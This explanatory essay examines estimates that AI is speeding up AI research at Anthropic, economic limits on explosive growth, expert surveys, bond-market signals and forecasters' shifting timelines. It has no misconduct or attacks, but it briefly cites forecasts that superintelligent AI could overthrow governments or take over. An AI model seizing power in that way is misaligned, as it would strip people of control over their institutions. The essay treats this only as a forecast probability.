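If AI capabilities are improving twice as fast, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster they are working. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

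Cotra first separates algorithms from training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their percentage growth rates roughly add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to contribute three units, three times as much as before. If they had instead contributed two units out of three, they would have to contribute five out of six, or 2.5 times as much. She gives a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

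*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, suggests that the lower end may be closer to the truth. It says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. If training compute contributed only a fifth of past growth, algorithms would have to improve 2.25 times as fast.

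The second step is to ask how much more work researchers must do to find better algorithms at that rate. They also need compute for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

pace of algorithmic progress = c × √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute keeps growing at the same rate, tripling the pace requires nine times the labour. Increasing the pace by a factor of 2 to 3 therefore requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

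This step is very sensitive to how much researchers matter compared with experiments. The table repeats the calculation for speed-ups within METR's range, assuming that training compute contributed half of past growth and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift if labour and experiments matter equally | Labour uplift if labour has half the weight of experiments |
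|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 22 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 125 |

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which would make the last column more relevant. His account therefore gives reasons both to lower and to raise the estimate.

The square-root formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 instead of 1, no amount of labour could more than double research effort. AI could then hardly have made algorithms improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast unless it also got more out of each experiment. If METR's estimate is right, it is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of how much the chip shortage limits research.

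Cotra's third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour uplift has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, the uplift needed today may be about 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

The growth equation suggests that this last adjustment could be much bigger. Suppose that algorithms doubled every six months at the old pace, that r is 1.2, and that researchers don't duplicate one another's work. Making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would then require a labour uplift of about 6 at first, about 15 after three months, and about 200 after a year. An uplift of 10 therefore fits these assumptions only if AI's contribution is quite recent. AI could have been contributing for longer if ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than an r of 1.2 implies.

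The staff's own estimate is close to Cotra's. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That is double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered them with little effort and because a faster individual doesn't mean an equally faster company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

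If employees overestimated their speed by the same factor of 1.5 as the developers in the 2025 trial, the 12 would become 8, which is still within Cotra's earlier range. A more serious problem is that someone who writes twelve times as much code, or produces charts they would never have made by hand, may honestly report 12 without doing a year's research in a month. Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

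There is also no agreed way to convert the survey figure into progress. After an earlier survey gave a labour uplift of 4, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered the possibility that Anthropic expected overall progress to double only when the survey figure reached 40. Redwood thought this would make sense only if the survey mostly captured people's impressions. The agreement between 10 and 12 therefore adds little, and Cotra's estimate depends almost entirely on METR's finding that the pace has doubled.

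### Whether the pace will keep rising

Cotra also considers the case where the acceleration compounds, because better AI makes researchers faster and they then improve AI sooner. In her naive extrapolation of this case, superintelligence arrives within a year.

Suppose AI progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and the pace doubles again each time AI makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. The first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, so after ten and a half months the pace is 16 times the old one. If the pace doubles only after every two years' worth of progress, reaching 16 times the old pace takes 21 months. If the pace doesn't rise, the coming year brings two more years' worth of progress, much like the last one.

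METR's headline figure can't show whether the pace has kept climbing since October 2025 or has settled at a new level. The ratio of 1.9 comes from fitting a line with one bend, which has a single slope after that date, so it is an average over the whole period since then. Cotra's third step implies that even a steady pace requires a rising labour uplift, so evidence of a rising uplift wouldn't rule out a settled pace. The survey figures doubled within months, but even if they were reliable, they would fit either a climbing pace or a steady one with ideas getting harder to find.

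The work that still needs people could also limit the speedup. If a tenth of the work still needs them, Amdahl's law caps the labour uplift at a factor of 10. That tenth probably includes the decisions people are most reluctant to hand over to AI.

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. This finding is important support for the extrapolation, but METR isn't confident in it. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. thezvi points out that the company redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't judge how close any of the limits are. Companies might also choose to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to do in September 2026, while METR was still at work.

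### How AI does on real research work

Data from other companies point to a much smaller role for AI working alone. In September 2026, OpenAI reported how often its models had succeeded from January to July at internal tasks of different lengths, and it extended the series in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period. Naam, who thinks the feedback loop is still far too weak to sustain itself, compares these figures with forecasts based on test scores.

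At Google, AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes. At OpenAI, the figure was about 16 minutes, which Naam had raised to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the tools. Estimates based on ECI scores and METR's time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high. Between June and October, OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

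Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR counts how long a generally skilled programmer would need, while the companies' own specialists may finish the same task up to ten times faster. Even after correcting for a full factor of ten, the benchmark estimates would still be about three or four times too long. Researchers may also hand over harder work whenever a new model arrives, which can keep the success rate at a given length flat even though the model has improved.

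AI with a short time horizon can still provide a large labour uplift if people can check its results quickly. An assistant that reliably finishes a fifteen-minute task in one minute could save an hour or more over a day, and one that fails at half of its longer tasks may still be worth using if failures are easy to spot. But developers can also lose more time on an assistant than it saves, as in the 2025 trial. Naam's data are therefore weak evidence against METR's estimate of the current pace, especially as they come from other companies with other models. They are stronger evidence against extrapolating from test scores to predict that AI will soon run research projects without people.

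Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tried models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), its staff graded six recent models by hand, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of test scores. Models with similar index scores can evidently differ widely in practical usefulness. This gap also fits the explanation that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case the lower figure of 1.4 would understate Anthropic's progress.

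Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But in research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also had trouble picking out the most important findings and preferred their own work to better work by people. Such a model can still save a researcher a lot of time, but someone else has to decide which results to build on.

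## From faster AI research to faster technology and growth

An AI model might propose a new battery material in an afternoon. A laboratory then has to make it and spend months charging and discharging test cells. If the material works, a company has to build a factory, regulators may have to approve the product, and carmakers have to redesign their cars around it. Better AI research speeds up the proposal much more than the later steps.

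Delays of this kind postpone a transition, but they do not always make it more gradual. Suppose every invention took exactly eight years to get from idea to use, and the flow of ideas rose tenfold in eighteen months. Eight years later, the flow of new products would also rise tenfold in eighteen months. In practice, delays vary widely. Software can reach users in a day, while a power station takes years, so a sudden burst of ideas would reach the economy gradually.

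### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI would probably compress a hundred years of technological progress into ten or fewer. That decade starts when AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers. Human research effort grows about 4 per cent a year. When they wrote, in March 2025, AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability got ten times cheaper each year and the stock of chips for running models grew about 2.5-fold.

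MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. Rough arithmetic gives a similar figure. Because ideas get harder to find, research effort has to keep growing just to maintain the pace of progress. At 4 per cent a year, it would grow about fiftyfold over the next hundred years. Doing the same work in a tenth of the time would take about ten times as much effort again, or about 500 times today's level.

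Their conservative case assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that there is no software feedback loop. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade, which would be enough for more than three hundred years of progress. That leaves room for a good deal of duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, as in the earlier examples, effort must rise about 8,000-fold instead of 600-fold under the growth equation, which is still far below ten million.

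The same equation shows how long the transition would take. If effort starts to grow fivefold a year while technology is advancing at its ordinary pace, progress becomes ten times faster after about 19 months with no duplication, and after about 32 months if λ is 0.6. So even the conservative case comes close to a fast transition, if thinking is the only input that matters.

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for the need for experiments and equipment by requiring ten times more research effort. They also expect AI to plan experiments far more carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They argue that even if none of this works, rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and similar fields could make up for a complete lack of progress in medicine or particle physics.

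This last reply weakens the claim it is meant to support. A century of progress concentrated in mathematics and computing could leave hospitals and power grids much as they would be after an ordinary decade. The tenfold allowance is also a guess. It assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, which may not be true for some questions.

### How much faster a new medicine could arrive

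MacAskill and Moorhouse say that human drug trials are hard to speed up. The table uses invented round numbers for a drug that takes twelve years to develop. In the middle column, AI speeds up only the search for a compound. In the last column, it also removes most of the delay in recruiting patients, organising trials, analysing results and reviewing the application.

| Stage | Years without AI | AI speeds up discovery | AI also speeds up administration |
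|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a compound and testing it in the laboratory and in animals | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Recruiting patients, organising trials, analysing results | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Treating patients and waiting for the effects | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Regulatory review | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Overall speed-up | – | 1.3 times | 2 times |

The four-year wait depends on the disease, not on how clever the researchers are. Doctors can see within days whether an antibiotic works, but it takes years to see whether a drug prevents dementia. Simulations of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug could rule out bad candidates earlier, but researchers would still have to test the rest in people.

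Even if each drug can be developed only twice as fast, the number of new drugs each year could grow by more than that. Suppose 100 candidates enter trials every year and 10 succeed. If AI chose candidates so well that 50 succeeded, the same number of trials would yield five times as many medicines, and twice as many trials would yield ten times as many. Medicine could therefore advance ten times faster even though every drug still took six years. But the extra drugs would reach patients only after those six years, and running more trials would require more clinics and volunteers.

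### Robots that build robots

The need to build factories is another obstacle, which Forethought argues AI could remove through an "industrial explosion". Today, extra machines are of little use without extra people to run them. If AI could control robots as well as people control their hands, robots could build more robots, along with the mines, power plants and factories they need. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could then double every few years or even every few months, judging by how quickly companies build factories and robots now. Some organisms copy themselves much faster, which suggests that doubling times of days or weeks may be physically possible.

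In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates the fastest rate at which the American economy could reproduce itself if machines did all the work. The calculation uses government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. Binder estimates that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months. Robots and chips make up so little of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the result.

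A cruder calculation gives a similar result. In their model of the American economy, Jones and Tonetti put the stock of buildings and equipment at 2.5 years of output and assume that 5 per cent of it wears out each year. If the economy reinvested everything it produced, it would add 40 per cent to the stock each year and lose 5 per cent to wear. The stock would then grow by 35 per cent a year and double in a little over two years. Binder probably gets faster growth because an economy devoted to expansion would build machines and power plants instead of houses and shops.

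These speeds are for an economy that is already automated. Binder also modelled what would happen if AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived today, when there are few robots and few machines to make them with. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, and the economy's overall production would take several years to double. If total output followed the same path as electricity, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test. So even this very optimistic account of industry includes a middle stage that would last for years and be noticeable to everyone.

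The account also assumes that AI that can do every desk job can operate machinery. Binder argues that remote work already includes tasks that require spatial reasoning and real-time control, and that robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can now fold laundry and assemble boxes. Repairing a pump in a mine is much harder than either of those tasks. If capable robots come several years after capable AI researchers, the industrial stage will start later, though possibly with better designs.

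### Weak links

In both Binder's calculation and Forethought's average across fields, the fastest parts of the economy raise the total. Jones and Tonetti expect the slowest parts, which they call weak links, to hold it down. Jones points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive.

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed:

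new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's costs that comes from those tasks, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks.

| Elasticity (σ) | Gain from perfecting all software (2% of the economy) | Gain from perfecting half of all paid work (a third of the economy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

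Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, at which infinitely productive AI in half of all paid work would raise output by less than a fifth. This assumes that the freed workers and machines don't move to the remaining tasks. If they all did, the gain in a simple version of the model would be nearly 80 per cent at the same elasticity. Binder relies on this kind of movement. If people were still needed for one task in twenty, everyone could move to those tasks, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That is plausible over a decade but not in a year, since accountants, for example, couldn't all become electricians that quickly.

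The two economists also simulate a future in which automation feeds back into research. In one version, they assume that AI continues automation at the pace seen across American business since 1950. In the other, they assume that the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has.

| | AI continues the past | The whole economy automates like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
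| Later growth | 2.5% a year in 2075 | Over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person by 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Growth does not accelerate quickly in either version. Even in the second, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an extreme, it takes about twenty years to rise from 4.2 per cent to nearly 10 per cent.

These results depend heavily on how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the past. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate that rate, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate was half as high, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. A bigger limitation is that a model fitted to earlier automation can't show whether AI will break the pattern. The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects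 that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model, since economists would have recognized its main parts ten years ago.

How much a weak link slows growth also depends on what kind it is. In the model, workers get better at their tasks by only 0.5 per cent a year, so anything that depends on them improves very slowly. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that after 2030 the main limits will be things like energy instead of human labour. A shortage of energy would still slow growth, but people can build power stations much faster than they can double their skills.

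### How quickly organisations change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society, but expect the pace to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. They call the belief that superintelligence will overcome these limits technological determinism, and give predictions of a compressed century as an example. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them happen on different timescales, so large economic effects take decades.

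A hospital that buys a diagnostic system, for example, has to decide who is responsible for its mistakes, retrain its staff and change how patients move between departments. Each hospital will do this at its own speed, so organisational change makes a transition more gradual as well as delaying it.

Binder replies that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, because an employer can give them instructions instead of reorganising around a new machine. Generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. But early adoption can be shallow. For example, employees may use a chatbot to write emails without changing how the company works.

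The two sides differ most over whether new organisations can replace old ones. If a software company run mostly by AI can win its rivals' customers within months, it hardly matters how slowly the rivals adapt. Courts, schools and hospitals have no such competitors, and patients can't easily go elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for public services and regulated industries than for software or AI research.

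### Nine objections and their weights

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assess nine reasons why AI able to do most or all human work might not bring explosive growth this century. They count growth as explosive if world output in any year is at least 30 per cent above its previous peak. The table gives their probability that each reason is enough to prevent explosive growth.

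| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | The rewards for allowing it are too large for lasting worldwide limits | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or equipment will run short | Land and energy leave room for output to grow about a hundredfold | 10–33% |
| Automation will be slow | Even slow automation would probably take no more than 40 years | 10–33% |
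| AI will be too unreliable to use widely | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks | 10–33% |
| Statistics will miss the growth | Official estimates of output have been fairly accurate | 10–33% |
| New ideas will be too hard to find | More AI workers would raise output even without new ideas | 1–10% |
| People will prefer human service | Output could still grow about eightfold under pessimistic assumptions | 1–10% |
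| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | 1–10% |
| Physical laws will limit growth | The economy is still very far from those limits | 1–10% |

On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. Smugglers got both out from the 1780s until Britain gave up in the 1840s. The example shows how hard it is to stop a valuable technology from spreading, but the smuggling went on for decades, and a rule that fails after twenty years can still stretch a two-year transition to twenty years.

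China offers a precedent for expanding equipment quickly. Its economy has sustained growth of around 10 per cent a year and once reached about 15. Explosive growth would require about 30 per cent, double China's peak, which is conceivable with help from AI. However, China was copying factories that already existed elsewhere and had a large supply of workers to move into them.

Their reply on slow automation matters most for speed. As in Amdahl's law, automating the last tasks helps the most, so growth speeds up towards the end even if automation proceeds steadily. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and freed resources move to the remaining tasks, output in their model rises as the inverse square of the share of tasks that still need people. With steady automation, the growth it causes is twice as fast as at the start when people do half of their present tasks, and ten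 times as fast when they do a tenth.

To reach ten times the starting rate within two years, AI would have to take over about 45 per cent of the tasks people still do in each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that between 2000 and 2023 machines took over about a third of the tasks American workers still did, or roughly 1.4 per cent a year. A two-year transition in the whole economy would therefore require about thirty times the recent rate of automation. At five times the recent rate, the same rise would take about thirteen years.

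If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be between 9 and 57 per cent, depending on where each one's probability fell within its range. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are not independent. For example, if AI proves very good at solving problems, it will find ways round several bottlenecks at once. They conclude that explosive growth is about as likely as not (33 to 66 per cent on their scale), and that a probability below 20 per cent would be unreasonably low. This estimate covers any time this century, so it is little help in judging whether the change would take two years or thirty.

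### What ordinary growth figures can reveal

National statistics would look about the same early in a slow transition as they would if a fast one had already begun in a few AI companies. The lack of any large effect of AI on national productivity, which people who expect a slow transition often cite, is therefore consistent with both. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, at their preferred elasticity, even perfect and unlimited software would raise output only once, by less than 1 per cent. The doubled pace of improvement that METR found inside Anthropic is a much smaller change to the economy than such software would be.

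Better statistics would help only a little. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised measured American growth by about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. Waiting may not help quickly either, because in Jones and Tonetti's simulation of AI as a continuation of the past, futures with full and incomplete automation look the same for the next 75 years, although one ends in explosive growth and the other in stagnation.

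Investment should rise before output does. Binder expects the arrival of AI that can do all human cognitive work to set off a rush for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, idle factories would reopen, and robot production would climb from almost nothing. Rapid growth in orders for robots, machine tools and power equipment would be an early sign that a transition was spreading beyond the laboratories, even while total output looked normal. If those orders stayed flat for several years after AI became able to do nearly all desk work, that would be strong evidence for the slower paths that Jones and Tonetti or Kapoor and colleagues describe.

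## What probabilities people give, and why they are hard to assign

Economic statistics may show little for years, so many people turn to expert judgement. Experts' probabilities for very rapid progress range from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. The questions they answer also vary widely, and few are about how long the transition would take.

### Surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents read an argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument was broadly correct.

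Respondents answered two other questions on the assumption that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after that point, and an 80 per cent chance after thirty years. The median chance of AI vastly better than people at every profession was 10 per cent after two years and 60 per cent after thirty.

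The 20 per cent figure is the closest of these to a probability for a fast transition, but the period it covers starts very late, when most of any middle stage would be over. It is also well below the even chance that respondents gave the argument. They may have expected much of the change to come between the second and fifth years, or agreed that the feedback loop could have this effect without expecting it to.

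Wording made a large difference elsewhere in the survey. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, which put the same point 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116.

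These answers are now mainly of historical interest. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of managing each of 33 of the 39 tasks within ten years. Solving a Millennium Prize Problem was one of the other six, and AI did it within three years. Between 2022 and 2023 alone, the expected date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, but the median answers on how fast change would be after that had barely moved since 2016.

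In a much smaller survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about acceleration. They questioned eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Each group estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would mean two years of AI progress at three times the 2018 to 2024 pace. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

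Both groups then supposed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5 per cent. Even supposing that progress tripled in speed, the superforecasters still thought extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year, were far less likely than the experts did. METR calls the results only suggestive, because the samples were tiny and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

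A threefold speed-up looks closer since METR estimated in October 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. The two measures are only loosely comparable, but if we treat them as the same, the pace would have to rise steadily from 2 to about 4.3 times the old pace over two years to average 3 times.

Economists expect much less to change. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents divided their probability among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people on most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. On average, economists gave this scenario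 14 per cent, superforecasters 13 per cent and the public 18 per cent.

The table shows the median forecasts for annual growth in the American economy in the late 2040s.

| Group | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist gave only a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7 per cent, the rate at which output doubles in about ten years. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires output to double in four years. As reasons to expect slower growth, the economists cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity, ageing populations, and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026),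 a summary of the survey, reports that some also doubted whether any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has.

According to Karger and colleagues, people's forecasts of long-run growth differed mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about whether it would arrive. Faster AI progress might therefore change these forecasts less than one would expect.

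The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3 per cent of the experts contacted finished it. Just two of the economists came from the survey's list of well-known names. The survey asked which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match in 2030, so the 14 per cent is not quite the chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report on a similar survey for this reason. It had reported a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, but the experts had predicted that 23 per cent of a panel would choose that description.

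### What interest rates imply

Bond prices contain a forecast by people with money at stake. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so they will lend only at a high interest rate. In a standard economic model,

real interest rate = δ + γ × g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, δ is how much people prefer the present to the future, and γ is how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer. If δ is 1 per cent and γ is 1, growth of 2 per cent a year implies an interest rate of 3 per cent after inflation, and growth of 30 per cent implies 31 per cent.

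Investors who are unsure which future they face will settle on a rate in between. With the same numbers, a 10 per cent chance that growth averages 30 per cent over the next decade raises the rate on a ten-year loan from 3 to about 4 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance raises it to about 9 per cent. Between 2010 and 2025, long-term inflation-protected American government bonds paid less than 3 per cent. If the model is right, bond investors in those years did not think explosive growth was likely soon. But they could have given it a 10 per cent chance without anyone noticing, since government borrowing or central banks can easily move rates by a percentage point.

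Markets may also price such distant events badly. An investor who spots the mistake may have to hold a losing position for years before others agree, which few fund managers can do. The investor might never collect the winnings if AI leads to disaster or the seizure of property. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which pushes interest rates down. The yield on a ten-year bond reflects growth over the whole decade, so it is weak evidence of how suddenly that growth would begin.

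### Individual forecasts in November 2026

Several well-known forecasters gave new probabilities in November 2026, after METR published its findings from Anthropic.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. He used "superintelligence" to mean AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

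In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Kokotajlo gave a chance above 50 per cent to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil gave it around 20 per cent. They disagreed mainly about the software feedback loop. Erdil doubted there was enough evidence that AI could make, say, ten years of progress in six months with a fixed stock of chips, and gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening within three years. His median date for full automation was 2040. This is consistent with the view he and Besiroglu took earlier, that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

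*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives forecasts from the AI Futures Project, including Kokotajlo's. All the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their probabilities that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 per cent. The blogger thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent.

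| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Within a year | About 33% |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
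| thezvi | AI that can take over AI research | In 2027 | Under 50% |

Most of these forecasts concern dates rather than durations, and a date limits the duration only if the starting point is also known. For example, if AI progress had already doubled in pace by October 2026, superintelligence within a year of Christiano's forecast would mean that AI went from double speed to superintelligence in little more than a year. Erdil's figure for ten years of progress in six months is more directly about speed. None of the five gives a probability that technology as a whole will advance ten times faster within two years.

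### Large revisions

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times since it published *AI 2027*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario used 2027 because Kokotajlo considered it the most likely single year, although his median was 2028 and his colleagues' medians were later. In December 2025 the group moved its dates later. Kokotajlo, quoted in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, said events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved the dates earlier.

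| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| December 2025 | AI replaces a company's programmers | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027 | 2027 |

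A large revision can be sound. By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 30 per cent chance, which is odds of 3 to 7, and then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 12 to 7, so the probability rises to 63 per cent.

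But forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next. Anyone who expects their probability to be higher next month, on average, should raise it now. For a yes-or-no question with a starting probability of p, the squares of all the revisions until the answer is known should also add up, on average, to p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for a forecast that starts at 30 per cent. A forecaster who went from 30 to 60, then to 25, 65 and 30, would have reached about 0.5. This could happen once by bad luck, but someone who did it on many questions would be overreacting to news. The table has too few revisions and too many changes of milestone to test this properly.

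The reasons for each revision are more informative. The December 2025 dates came from a new model, after the group had found a programming bug and a mistaken assumption in the old one, so its method was still unsettled. In April 2026 AI Futures Project had new evidence that METR's time horizons were doubling faster than it had assumed. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that AI would need to replace programmers from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Opus 4.6 also contributed to the faster trend, so he may have counted it twice. In August the group began to rely mainly on how much AI speeds up coding, and its dates hardly changed. That is mildly reassuring, although the same people chose the inputs.

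The November revision is harder to judge. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4 per cent chance of this. The model may be good and the event rare, or the model may be wrong. Suppose that in August someone had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the model was badly wrong, and that a better one would have implied a 40 per cent chance of the event. The event would then raise their probability that the model was badly wrong to just over half.

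The group kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimates. When it required a match only to the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. However, futures with a very low probability under a model are a weak basis for a forecast, and the group couldn't establish why the model had gone wrong. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and one that assumed no further acceleration still gave the end of 2027. It was therefore reasonable to move the dates earlier, but how far depends on METR's estimate, which has a wide margin of error.

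Much of this evidence was also available before November. thezvi argues that people who took AI companies' statements about their own progress seriously should have changed their estimates months earlier, and worries that some are now overreacting. If so, part of the swing was a late response to earlier evidence.

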